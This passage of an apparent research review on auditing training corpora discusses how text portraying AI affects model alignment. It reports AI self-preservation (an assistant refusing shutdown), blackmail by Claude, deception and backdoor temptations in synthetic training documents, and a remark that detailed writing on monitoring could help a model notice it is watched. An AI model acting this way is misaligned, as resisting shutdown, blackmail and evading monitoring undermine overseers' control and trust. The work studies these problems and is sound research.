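Whether the added text portrayed AI as aligned or misaligned clearly mattered for the base models. The aligned portrayals lowered the rate from 45% to 9% and worked about as well on the unmatched questions, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. The misaligned portrayals had a much weaker effect when they were spread throughout training. They raised the rate by six points on matched questions and left it at 40% on unmatched ones. The filtered model's lower rates are harder to interpret because the filter removed both good and bad portrayals.

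A model that guessed, or that always picked the first option, would score 50%, because each question appeared with its options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position of all the models. Its 45% therefore reflects the lack of a consistent tendency in its answers about how an AI behaves more than an inclination towards betrayal, and the same is true of the 51%. The aligned portrayals did produce a consistent tendency, as did the late misaligned portrayals, for which the score of 74% is well above guessing.

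The difference between the two kinds of text may reflect how familiar the bad behaviour already was. If the web already has many misaligned AIs and few that face a serious temptation and resist it, another 1% of the first kind adds little. The experiment can't confirm this because it did not measure how many portrayals of each kind the original corpus contained, but an audit could count them. The timing results complicate the explanation, since a tenth as many misaligned portrayals had a far larger effect when they came late in training. An auditor who pools pretraining and midtraining text would miss this effect of timing.

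Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. Their standard errors, mostly one or two points, come from varying the prompt's wording and don't measure how much the results would change if a model were trained again on the same text. This is a serious concern for a rise of six points, though a minor one for a fall of 36.

The aligned portrayals had limited effects. On personality questions, the base model trained on them scored lower for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but hardly differed on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure. Most of the personality differences disappeared after post-training. The aligned portrayals also didn't protect models against emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four began giving broadly misaligned answers.

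### The model that saw bad AIs and ended up better

The model with misaligned portrayals throughout its training was the worst of the four main base models, but after post-training it unexpectedly did better than the unfiltered model, choosing the misaligned action on 21% of matched questions against 34%. It also did better when the prompt did not ask for a harmless assistant (27% against 35%) and on the unmatched questions (15% against 31%).

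The researchers suggest that a model trained on plenty of bad behaviour early on may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to target. They cite earlier work in which some toxic text in pretraining made models easier to detoxify. The idea is plausible, but this model's misalignment rate had already fallen sharply before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining (about 8.4 billion tokens), even though the density of misaligned portrayals in its data had not changed. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup and have no clear explanation. Because there was only one model of this kind, chance is also possible.

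When the misaligned portrayals came late, the rates were 42% and 43% against 34%, in the order the hypothesis predicts. So after post-training, the experiment supports self-fulfilling misalignment for text near the end of training, but shows the opposite effect for text spread throughout it. Aligned portrayals helped at every stage, though post-training sometimes undid a little of the benefit. For example, without a system prompt, the rate for the model that had seen them throughout rose from 9% to 13% after post-training. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch between the portrayals, which concerned AIs that deceive people or seek power, and the safety examples in the post-training data, which mostly concerned users asking for dangerous or toxic material.

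### Stories diluted the conduct

Science fiction was one of the six forms in the main experiment, but those passages were short and dealt with the same dilemmas as the test questions. In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues tried material closer to the fiction people read. They added each of two sets of stories to midtraining on a filtered corpus. One set was 5,219 public-domain stories with a good AI written into them, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other was 28,872 stories about a virtuous entity named only by a special symbol.

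Both sets of stories did much worse than the documents written around the dilemmas. However, when the prompt told the model trained on the second set that it was the character in those stories, its misalignment rate fell below the unfiltered model's. This suggests that the model had learned something about that character but had not applied it to AI assistants in general.

The weak result has several possible explanations. The researchers think the main one may be that the successful documents resembled the test questions. Generalising from kindness on a river journey to refusing to deceive its developers may be too hard for a small model. Most of the text in the stories is also about other things. The rewritten books average about 169,000 tokens, against 740 for the documents written around the dilemmas, and in many of the books the AI is not the main character.

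Dilution is also a problem for an auditor. If the auditor counts one of those books and one film summary as one portrayal each, the count doesn't show how little of the book is about the AI. If the auditor assigns every token of the book to the category, text about Huck and the river is counted as portrayal of AI. To measure the amount of AI conduct, the auditor has to label the passages in which the AI acts and count their tokens.

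### Aligned documents are also about misalignment

Tice and colleagues told the models writing the synthetic documents to explain why the AI chose its action and why it would not choose the other one. As a result, many aligned documents describe the misaligned option at some length. In one, an AI finds a security gap that would let it keep its access after its permissions expire. It considers creating a hidden backdoor, then reports the gap. The misaligned documents have the same structure, but the AI chooses the misaligned option.

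A classifier that looks for words such as "deception" and "self-preservation", or a human who labels topics, would therefore find the same topics in both sets of text. The results differ because of which action the AI takes and the reasons given for it, and no one could have predicted that difference from a codebook that records only whether a passage mentions misalignment.

It also means that the aligned documents described the temptation to misbehave as well as the good behaviour. The model may have benefited from seeing the AI refuse it. The researchers lean towards this view, and contrast the model with the filtered one, which had read very little about AIs in high-stakes situations. Testing this view would take a third set of documents, in which AIs behave well and no alternative is mentioned. Without that comparison, passages in which an AI considers and rejects misconduct need their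 own label, because they could be more or less useful than passages that show only good behaviour.

### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI published *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a partial replication by Tomek Korbak and eight colleagues. They started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and made three versions. They trained one on 230,000 of the aligned documents from the earlier experiment (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, leaving out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

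On the two-option questions from the original experiment, the three models ranked in the expected order. The model trained with aligned documents did best, and the one trained with misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than before, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models also chose the aligned action much more often than the small models had.

The order did not hold across seven chat tests, which covered topics such as deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT traffic and compliance with OpenAI's own behaviour rules. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored similarly on five of them. The model trained on aligned documents behaved better on a test of blackmail, while the one trained on misaligned documents behaved better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being. Both models scored at least as well on every chat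 test as the model trained on neither kind of document.

Agentic tests, where the model acts with software tools, checked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on coding problems that had no honest solution. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly, but their ranking varied by test. For example, the model trained on aligned documents had the best score for not falsifying logs and the worst for verifying long documents.

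The researchers tentatively explain the chat results by suggesting that documents about aligned and misaligned AIs both make alignment more salient to the model, which lets reinforcement learning teach it good behaviour more efficiently. If so, a document's topic matters more than whether the AI in it behaves well or badly, at least by the end of training. An auditor would then care more about how much text deals with AIs in moral difficulty than about the balance of good and bad endings.

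The experiment can't establish this, because the comparison model was given no extra documents. Some of the improvement might come from additional training on any well-organised prose about difficult decisions, whether or not it mentions AI. A fourth model trained on neutral documents about AI and a fifth trained on documents about something else would each have helped. OpenAI also raises the possibility that models which have read about alignment tests may be better at recognising when they are in one, in which case they would score better without behaving better elsewhere.

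The salience reading fits the anomaly in the earlier experiment, where early exposure to portrayals of misaligned AIs preceded a lower rate of misalignment after post-training. It fits the late portrayals less well. Tice and colleagues found that misaligned documents in midtraining left the post-trained model worse than the unfiltered one, and OpenAI also added its documents shortly before post-training. The two studies differ in model size, amount of text and type of post-training, any of which might explain the conflict. OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning is a strong candidate, since more reinforcement learning improved behaviour on nearly all the chat tests, whichever documents the model was trained on. The safest conclusion is that whether portrayals are good or bad affects answers to questions that resemble them, but that the effect on other behaviour after heavy post-training is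 still uncertain.

### Anthropic's claim about stories of evil AI

Anthropic has made a stronger claim about its own models, writing on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). Euronews described this as a discovery about fictional stories, but the quotation would also cover news articles and essays, which matters when deciding which formats to count. The longer version in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* adds that post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

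In the more careful technical post behind the announcement, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned" its expectations of AIs from science fiction. They concluded this partly by ruling out post-training as the source, but that does not show whether the model was drawing on AI characters in the pretraining text or on the many human blackmailers who also appear there.

To test whether stories could change a model's behaviour, researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less in their tests than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or anything like the test scenarios. In a later experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, some 30 million tokens, to a larger set of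 documents about the constitution. Many of these stories narrated an AI's thoughts and feelings as it calmly handled ordinary difficult conversations. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3.

This shows that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues do not report training a model without science fiction about evil machines, or with extra amounts of it. Good stories might reduce blackmail just as much if the tendency came from text about human villains, or if the model had not clearly learned how an AI should act in such a situation.

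These stories worked, whereas the rewritten classics did not. Anthropic's models were much more capable, which may have helped them apply a lesson from one setting to another. The stories were also far shorter than a rewritten novel, at about 2,500 tokens each in the later set, and they concentrated on how the AI made its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features mattered. They suspect that the emphasis on psychological health was important, but concede that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

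## AI characters speaking in the first person, and assistant-style dialogue

A robot that narrates a novel and a chatbot that answers a user are both AI characters speaking in the first person. Only the chatbot is also taking part in an assistant-style dialogue, in which one party asks for something and another, either a person or an AI, gives a helpful answer.

### Speaker and format

| | A request and a helpful answer | Any other format |
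|---|---|---|
| An AI speaks | A chatbot transcript pasted into a blog post | A robot's monologue in a novel |
| A human speaks | An electrician answering a question on a forum | A diary |

The pasted transcript is both AI speech and assistant-style dialogue. The monologue is only AI speech, the electrician's answer is only assistant-style dialogue, and the diary is neither.

Suppose a sample contains 30 robot monologues, 20 chatbot transcripts and 950 forum answers by people. An auditor who merged the two categories would report 1,000 passages, and a reader might conclude that AI speakers are common in the corpus, although an AI speaks in only 50 of those passages. Reporting each cell of the table separately avoids this problem and takes no extra work once labellers have recorded speaker and format.

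Anything an AI says in its own voice should count, even if it doesn't use the word "I". A chatbot may explain how to reset a router without ever saying "I", and a robot in a novel may call itself "this unit". Labellers can add a flag where the AI describes itself, as in "I am a language model and have no wishes". Such a sentence is also a claim about AI, so a model could learn it either as a fact or as part of a character.

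### Separating the speaker from the writer

Most of the hard cases become easier if the codebook separates the speaker from the writer. The speaker is the character the text presents as talking. The writer is whoever produced the words, and people wrote the lines of nearly every robot in fiction.

When a forum user pretends to be a bot and types "BEEP BOOP, THIS UNIT REQUIRES OIL", the speaker is an AI character, just as it would be if a novelist had written the line. If the text reveals the pretence, the speaker is the human. For example, if a narrator describes her brother answering the phone in a robot voice, the speaker is her brother.

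AIs also pass themselves off as people. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In the full exchange, the speaker is an AI. But if someone pasted only that message into a blog post, labellers would reasonably mark the speaker as human, and a model trained on the post would have no better evidence of who wrote the message.

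An uploaded human mind is harder to classify. "I was Marta until they scanned me, and I still miss the taste of oranges" comes from a character who runs on a computer but thinks of herself as a person. Like an AI model, and unlike many fictional robots, she can be copied, paused or deleted. Marks and colleagues point out that characters who are comfortable with being turned off, or with working alongside copies of themselves, are uncommon in fiction. Stories about uploads at least raise these subjects. But uploads usually talk like the humans they were, and most readers of an audit would not expect "AI" to include them. The codebook should give them their own value in the speaker field and leave them out of the main count.

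When a newspaper prints an interview with a chatbot, only the chatbot's answers count as AI speech. The fictional-or-factual field separates those answers from a robot's lines in a novel. The interview is also assistant-style dialogue if the journalist asks for help, for example with "Can you explain inflation?" A question like "Do you resent your makers?" doesn't qualify because it isn't a request for help.

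An essay presented as written by an AI counts as AI speech if the AI speaks as itself, as in "I have no body, and I would like to tell you what that is like." It counts even if an editor rewrote half of it or a human made up the whole thing. A gardening guide that a chatbot wrote and a company published under an employee's name does not count, because nothing in it presents an AI as speaking. Chatbots can sound human even when they aren't pretending to be. In an example from Marks and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar.

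A record of the writer (human, machine or unknown) would make a useful eighth field, though labellers will often have to choose "unknown".

### Why the passage is the natural unit

AI speech, like portrayals of AI, can be a tiny fraction of a long book. Suppose a 300-page novel, with 300 words a page, contains one line of robot dialogue, "Your shuttle is ready, madam, and I have packed your coat." If the auditor labels whole documents and then counts their words, all 90,000 words go into the category because of an eleven-word line, which overestimates the amount of AI speech by a factor of about 8,000. If the auditor labels the novel by its main content, the line isn't counted at all.

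The count for AI speech should cover the words the AI speaks, including the narration when the AI is the narrator. Labellers need to see more text than they count, because a novel may introduce a character called Ada as the ship's computer long before Ada speaks. Developers split long documents into sequences of limited length for training, and a model can't use text outside a sequence to work out who is talking. Labellers should therefore see about as much surrounding text as the model would have had. If they still can't tell that Ada is a computer, the right label is "unclear", even if the rest of the novel makes it clear.

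For dialogue, the passage is the request and its answer. A chatbot log with 100 words from the user and 400 from the chatbot therefore counts as 500 words of assistant-style dialogue and 400 words of AI speech.

### Four sources of requests and answers

| Source | Who answers | Also AI speech? |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer pages | Mostly people | Only where a bot answers |
| Customer-service scripts | An employee or a bot with set lines | Only if the text presents a bot |
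| Chatbot logs | A chatbot | Yes |
| Synthetic instruction data | A model playing an assistant | Usually |

Question-and-answer pages are probably the most familiar form of assistant-style dialogue. Forums, customer support pages and lists of frequently asked questions together made up 2% of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled, though not every such page contains a helpful answer. The codebook can count an answer as helpful if it is an attempt to meet the request, even if its facts are wrong, but a reply such as "Search before you post" would not count.

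Customer-service scripts give employees lines such as "I'm sorry to hear that. May I have your order number?" The tone is close to a chatbot's, and the employee, like a chatbot, follows rules that someone else wrote. The employee also represents a company, which may prefer not to pay a refund. A volunteer on a forum has no such interest, so it makes sense to record customer-service scripts and forum replies separately.

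People post chatbot logs on social media, and researchers have released large collections of them, including LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sampled 18,777 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) took user prompts from WildChat.

The AI in a conversation log does not always behave like an assistant. Lu and colleagues held simulated conversations with three openly available models and tracked how far each model's internal state moved from its usual one. Coding and writing tasks kept the models near their usual character, while conversations about a user's emotional troubles, or about whether AI is self-aware, moved them away from it. When the researchers prompted the models to play characters who would go along with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of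 the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of question without such a prompt. People probably also share bizarre conversations more often than dull ones. Labellers should therefore grade the AI's conduct in a log as they would in any other portrayal of an AI.

Synthetic instruction data is requests and answers written by a model at developers' direction. It is standard in post-training, and it matters to a corpus auditor when developers also use it in midtraining. A sample of web pages won't reveal it, so the auditor has to sample the midtraining data or get the amount from the developer's records. It also needs a separate total because its effect, like that of the portrayals Tice and colleagues added, may depend on when it comes in training.

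For each combination of model and personality, Maiya and colleagues generated 10,000 responses in which the model described its own character and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model. In response to one prompt for a long Wikipedia-style biography, the model wrote about "Llama" in the third person. This is still assistant-style dialogue with an AI speaking, even where the AI never says "I". The conversations between copies contain AI speech but usually no request, so they belong in the same category as the robot's monologue. Maiya and colleagues used all of this data for post-training, but they have published it, so another developer's web crawl could pick it up.

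### How much recent web text comes from chatbots

The best recent figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). Pew ran a detector of AI-written text on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive from which developers take much of their pretraining text. It sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, so perhaps a tenth of the pages flagged in July 2026 are false positives.

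Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in a snapshot carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center, so this estimate rests on 1,500 pages at most. The share also varies by type of site. In January 2026 the detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Two developers who filter the same crawl differently could therefore end up with very different amounts of machine-written text.

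All these figures describe who wrote the text, not who is speaking in it. Many of the flagged pages may be product descriptions and guides in which no AI speaks. If a chatbot spoke as itself on 2% of the flagged pages, that would be one in 500 of all pages, and at 20% it would be one in 50. Pew's data can't show which is closer to the true share.

Searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model" would come closer, and it takes little enough compute to run on a whole corpus. Pew counted several stylistic habits this way, including em dashes, which have become about twice as frequent since 2023, but it did not report any phrases that chatbots use to identify themselves. Counting those phrases would miss every transcript in which the chatbot answers without using one. It would also include articles by people who quote the phrases to mock them, the same confusion of use and mention that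 inflates counts of hate speech. An auditor could estimate how many matches are people quoting a chatbot by labelling the speaker in a few hundred of them. Estimating how many transcripts the search misses would require checking a random sample of transcripts for the phrases.

### Tracing a refusal to be shut down

Whether AI speech in a corpus matters is a separate question from how much of it there is. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to trace particular answers back to the training text behind them. An influence function estimates how much the probability of an answer would change if developers gave slightly more weight to one training sequence, z:

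influence of z = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

In this formula, f is the log-probability of the answer and L(z) is the model's prediction error on the sequence z. Training on z pushes the model's parameters in the direction −∇L(z), and ∇f is the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the overall training error, since the parameters move more easily in some directions than in others. If the adjusted push raises the answer's probability, the influence is positive.

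A user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. Grosse and colleagues used a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters to search for text that was influential for this answer. The top sequence came from a novel in which HAL, a ship's computer, tells the crew that it enjoys working with human beings while they prepare to abandon it. Most of the other top sequences were also science fiction about AIs that behave like living things and often want to survive, but the second was about a man close to death in a desert. For a much smaller model, the top sequences only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing".

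HAL speaks only some of the lines in the passage from the novel. Much of the rest is a crew member's thoughts, including his suspicion that HAL is lonely. The passage might have been influential because of how HAL speaks, how a human describes HAL, or both. The desert story has no AI in it, so an audit that counted only AI speech would miss the second most influential sequence the researchers found.

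In two other cases, the assistant gave a ruthless plan for making paperclips or said it wanted to become superintelligent. Almost all the influential text for those answers was articles about catastrophic risks from AI, which belong in the category of arguments about AI risk. So the category that mattered seems to have depended on the question, even within one model.

These traces have serious limitations. The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the researchers calculated influence on pretrained models and searched only a fraction of the corpus. The method also estimates the effect of small changes near the end of training, so it can miss how a model first learned something. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that it performed poorly in most settings. One fundamental reason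 they give is that changes in a model's parameters do not necessarily correspond to changes in its behaviour.

The HAL result is therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as a measurement. It may also be out of date, because a corpus from before 2023 would have held few chatbot transcripts, whereas a current one includes transcripts of real chatbots discussing their own shutdown. If someone repeated the search today, those transcripts could well displace HAL in the results.

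### The thinly specified assistant

Science fiction could have such influence partly because developers said little about who the assistant was. In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) argues that when researchers first asked a language model to play a helpful AI assistant, its training data contained no such character. Marks and colleagues describe how one research team prompted a model in 2021 with fourteen conversations in which the assistant was helpful. The blog post *Signifier flotation devices* (2025) calls Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, a descendant of the assistant in that team's paper. According to nostalgebraist, examples like these left most of the character's personality undefined, and later models filled it in from what people wrote about earlier ones.

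Amazon's Alexa and the computer-controlled characters in video games already appeared in corpora, so the claim that no such character existed is a little too strong. Marks and colleagues report that internal features related to such chatbots are commonly active when a model answers users. This is some of the more direct evidence for counting AI speech, though it does not show what the features contribute to the answers.

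In a comment on *the void*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger accepts most of the essay but disputes that writing about misaligned AI makes misalignment much more likely. He imagines a model that could end up with either a good or a bad persona. Discussion of misalignment in the corpus might shift the personas' relative weights by "a couple bits", while post-training shifts them by many orders of magnitude more.

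Each bit doubles the odds, so two bits multiply them by four. If post-training then makes the bad persona a million times less likely, the factor of four hardly matters. Another commenter replied that many characters would produce good answers throughout training, including some that were only hiding their intentions. If the bad persona is one of these, it fits the training examples as well as the good one does, so post-training doesn't change the odds between them and the factor of four remains. This reply is convincing for characters that behave identically in training, but we can't tell from it whether real models contain any. A third commenter doubted that training updates odds in this way, and thought that Hubinger's point would at best halve the worry.

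Another participant suggested that models learn more from the traces of earlier chatbots in their corpora than from any discussion of AI. The example was Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot persona that became notorious in early 2023 for hostile and emotional replies. A base model that has read about Sydney might take on that role when placed in a chatbot's position. If developers then penalised every mention of Sydney, the next model might learn to conceal the resemblance. If this is right, chatbot logs and news interviews deserve more attention in an audit than old robot novels.

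The evidence is thin, though. The commenter presents the Sydney example as hypothetical, and another participant links to what they believe is a single real case. Researchers could give base models an opening such as "I am an AI assistant called" and count how often the continuation includes ChatGPT, Claude or Sydney. That would show whether a model links the role to existing assistants, but not whether it behaves like them. To test behavior, commenters proposed giving the same assistant training to a base model from before ChatGPT and to a later one. The results would be hard to interpret because newer models differ from older ones in much more than their chatbot text.

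### An assistant close to human professions

The assistant's missing details might also have come from people. Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant with other characters inside three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from *reviewer* and *teacher* to *robot* and *leviathan*. For each role, they collected 1,200 in-character answers from each model and averaged its internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) over the answers that fitted the role. They also averaged the activations when the model answered as itself.

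They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional roles, such as evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant was almost at the professional end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles. It was somewhere in the middle on the other directions. The roles most similar to it overall included *generalist*, *interpreter* and *synthesizer*. No model's top five included a robot or another AI.

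Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the other roles from the average for the Assistant and called the result the Assistant Axis. To find out what the axis represented before post-training, they took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. As they steered further towards the Assistant, the speakers in the completions more often described supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. They mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose much less often. The researchers conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters in pretraining and that post-training adds associations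 such as being an AI.

This supports counting helpful answers by people, which an audit restricted to AI speakers would omit. It supports counting the question-and-answer format less directly, because the roles are professions, and a consultant can be just as helpful in a report as in a reply to a question. Counting only requests and answers may therefore miss much of the relevant human text. Whether good conduct carries over from such people to the Assistant is part of the larger question of what models learn from human characters.

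AI characters may also matter more than the experiment's conclusion suggests. Web pages that contain "My job is to" mostly have human authors, so a base model is likely to continue with a human job. An opening that mentioned a computer would have been a fairer test of whether the base model already links helpfulness with AI. Both base models also date from 2024. Pew's detector flagged under 4% of .com pages at the start of that year, and the share more than doubled over the next two years. Newer crawls contain far more chatbot output, so models trained on them may associate the Assistant with AI before post-training begins.

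### Robots in stories and AIs in chats

A model may represent a robot in a novel differently from a chatbot in a transcript. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma 3 4B, a small post-trained model, when it answered users as itself, when it answered them while playing a role, and when it wrote a story with a character in it. The roles were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that often match a recognisable concept, and kept the features that distinguished the situations.

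Danilov and colleagues found that the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles it played in chat, at three successive depths in the model, but only 1, 7 and 4 with story characters. Features that make the model talk like an assistant were also absent from the stories at the two deeper levels. They confirmed their main findings on a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B. These results give labellers a reason to treat a chatbot playing a pirate as an AI speaker with a role, and to keep it separate from a pirate in a story.

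The gap between chats and stories may be smaller than it looks. About 60% of the features found only in stories relate to getting a story started and have little to do with the characters. The story prompts asked for a character expressing an emotion but didn't specify an AI, so the researchers never compared a robot in a story with a robot in a chat. Separate features also don't prevent a model from learning across the two. Anthropic's fictional stories about well-behaved AIs improved how Claude acted in tests where it was not writing a story. Reporting AI speech in stories and in dialogue as separate totals would let researchers test whether one has more effect than the other.

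## Arguments about AI risk

An argument about AI risk gives reasons for or against a claim about what AI systems will do or what could go wrong with them. One example is the claim that a capable system will resist shutdown because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Another is the reply that machines have no such wishes. Several other kinds of text cover the same subject without arguing anything.

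| Invented sentence | Kind of text | Why it isn't a risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| "The crane's controller bolted the door before the engineer reached the switch." | Portrayal | It shows one AI's act and claims nothing about others |
| "In 14 of 200 trials, the model disabled the script that would have shut it down." | Report of an experiment | It states what a model did |
| "The committee votes on Tuesday on a bill to require an off switch." | Policy news | The people acting are legislators |
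| "We end each episode after 1,000 steps and average the returns." | Technical text | It makes no claim about good or bad conduct |

Documents often mix risk arguments with other kinds of text. The results section of a paper may report a model's misconduct, and the discussion section may then cite it as evidence that larger models will do the same. Only the discussion section is a risk argument. Policy news can also contain a risk argument, for example if a reporter quotes a senator's reasons for fearing the technology.

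A bare prediction, such as "AI will turn on us by 2040", gives no reason, but it gets the same labels as an argument, with an AI as the acting agent and "argued" as the mode. It should have its own flag because the main experiments on how models learn from claims used plain assertions, and those results may not hold for reasoned essays.

### Four documents that test the definition

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns everything, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. It is a risk argument, even though an AI acts in it, because the AI stands for any machine with a badly chosen goal and the writer is using it to argue for a general claim. If the writer also gives the machine a name and a factory and narrates its first week, the passage is a portrayal as well.

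*AI 2027* is harder to classify because it uses a story to make a forecast believable. Labelling it by purpose would put the whole document under arguments. Labelling each passage separately works better. Passages that follow Agent-4 at work then count as portrayals, and those that explain why a company would miss the warning signs count as arguments.

In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a new model. A passage reporting that the model lied to a tester is a factual portrayal rather than an argument. The argument usually comes later, where the developer explains why the finding doesn't make the model too dangerous to release. System cards may therefore contribute more arguments against risk than for it.

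A sceptic's essay that describes a machine takeover at length in order to call it absurd belongs in the category, with a label recording that the author denies the claim. It is less certain that a model trained on the essay would learn the denial. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents containing false claims, each headed with a warning that it was false. When asked directly, the models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy, but training on them could still increase belief in the claims, though the warnings weakened the effect. This result shows only that a short disclaimer is weak protection, and it may not apply to an essay that argues against takeover on every page.

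### Denials and safeguards

The category should include arguments against AI risk, recorded under a separate value. Suppose two corpora each contain 600 passages predicting that AI systems will deceive people, but the first also contains 100 passages denying this and the second contains 2,000. Counting only pessimistic text would give the same figure for both, even though a model trained on the second would be exposed to far more denials than predictions.

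Proposals for safeguards need a third value. "Log every command" counts only when it comes with a claim about conduct, as in "Log every command, because an agent may hide its tracks." These proposals are labeled separately because they could do harm in a different way. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching. A model could use that knowledge regardless of what it had learned to expect of AI systems in general.

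### Learning a claim and applying it

Risk arguments can change a model's behavior only if the model learns the claims, treats them as being about itself, and acts on them. The evidence is strong for the first step and much weaker for the other two.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a model from 2020, on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. One was the German-speaking Pangolin, and another was Aardvark, which answers with a country's calling code. The training text contained no examples of these seven chatbots' answers. Even small models learned to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. After fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, against 2% without fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attributed to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description,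 accuracy rose to 17%. When the prompt named the chatbot's maker instead of the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts, the best model's accuracy was 9%.

A hundred essays that make the same point in different words may teach a model more than a hundred copies of one essay, and an audit that counts them the same way would not show this difference.

Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when sources disagree. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and other training text confirmed one version for 40 of them. When one outlet was right three times out of four, the model repeated that outlet's version for 92% of the remaining chatbots. The test measured only recall, but it suggests that models don't simply absorb whichever claim is most common. Whether the rest of the corpus supports the sceptics or the pessimists could therefore affect which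 of them the model believes.

A model can learn a claim about AI systems without applying it to itself. Berglund and colleagues compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until he realizes he may be Brad Pitt.

Base models seem to be in roughly this position. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, followed two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through 66 stages of pretraining, and OLMo 2 through post-training as well. Stock chatbot denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used in post-training. Training on those conversations made first-person talk as an AI the default. Even then, a post-trained model asked to write its own diary described an ordinary human day. The largest model had 1.4 billion parameters, and commercial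 assistants get far more post-training, so they may identify with AI much more firmly. On this evidence, web text about AI would become relevant to a model's picture of itself mainly after post-training has cast it as an AI.

Models seem to describe themselves using general ideas about AI. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models from six developers to predict how often they would do things like lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer, and compared the predictions with the models' measured behaviour in different situations. When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour (1 would be perfect), while their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" had a correlation of 0.16. Showing them the exact test questions raised these correlations to 0.24 and 0.28 respectively.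 The models appeared to rely on a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which matched each model's behaviour about as well as its self-predictions did.

This supports the idea that general claims carry over to the self-description. It gives less support to the idea that the self-description governs conduct, since the two were only weakly related. Models also estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. A model trained on many warnings about AI might apply them less to itself than to other systems.

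Changing a model's self-description directly may have more effect. Chua and others report in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) that training models only to claim that they were conscious also shifted their preferences about shutdown, monitoring and autonomy. But those models were trained to make statements about themselves, so an essay about AI in general would affect such preferences less directly, if at all.

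### When claims and examples conflict

A post-trained assistant has been trained on many examples of good conduct, but also on web text warning that AI will behave badly. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) illustrates the worry with a model that was trained on predictions of an AI coup in 2028 and behaved well in every training example dated before then. If deployed in 2028, the model could follow either the predictions or the examples.

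They tested a harmless version of this conflict. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, on conversations in which it refused all medical questions, and also on statements that it should answer questions about certain parts of the body. For those parts, they measured how far the statements moved the model towards a reply that began with "Sure" and away from one that began with "Sorry":

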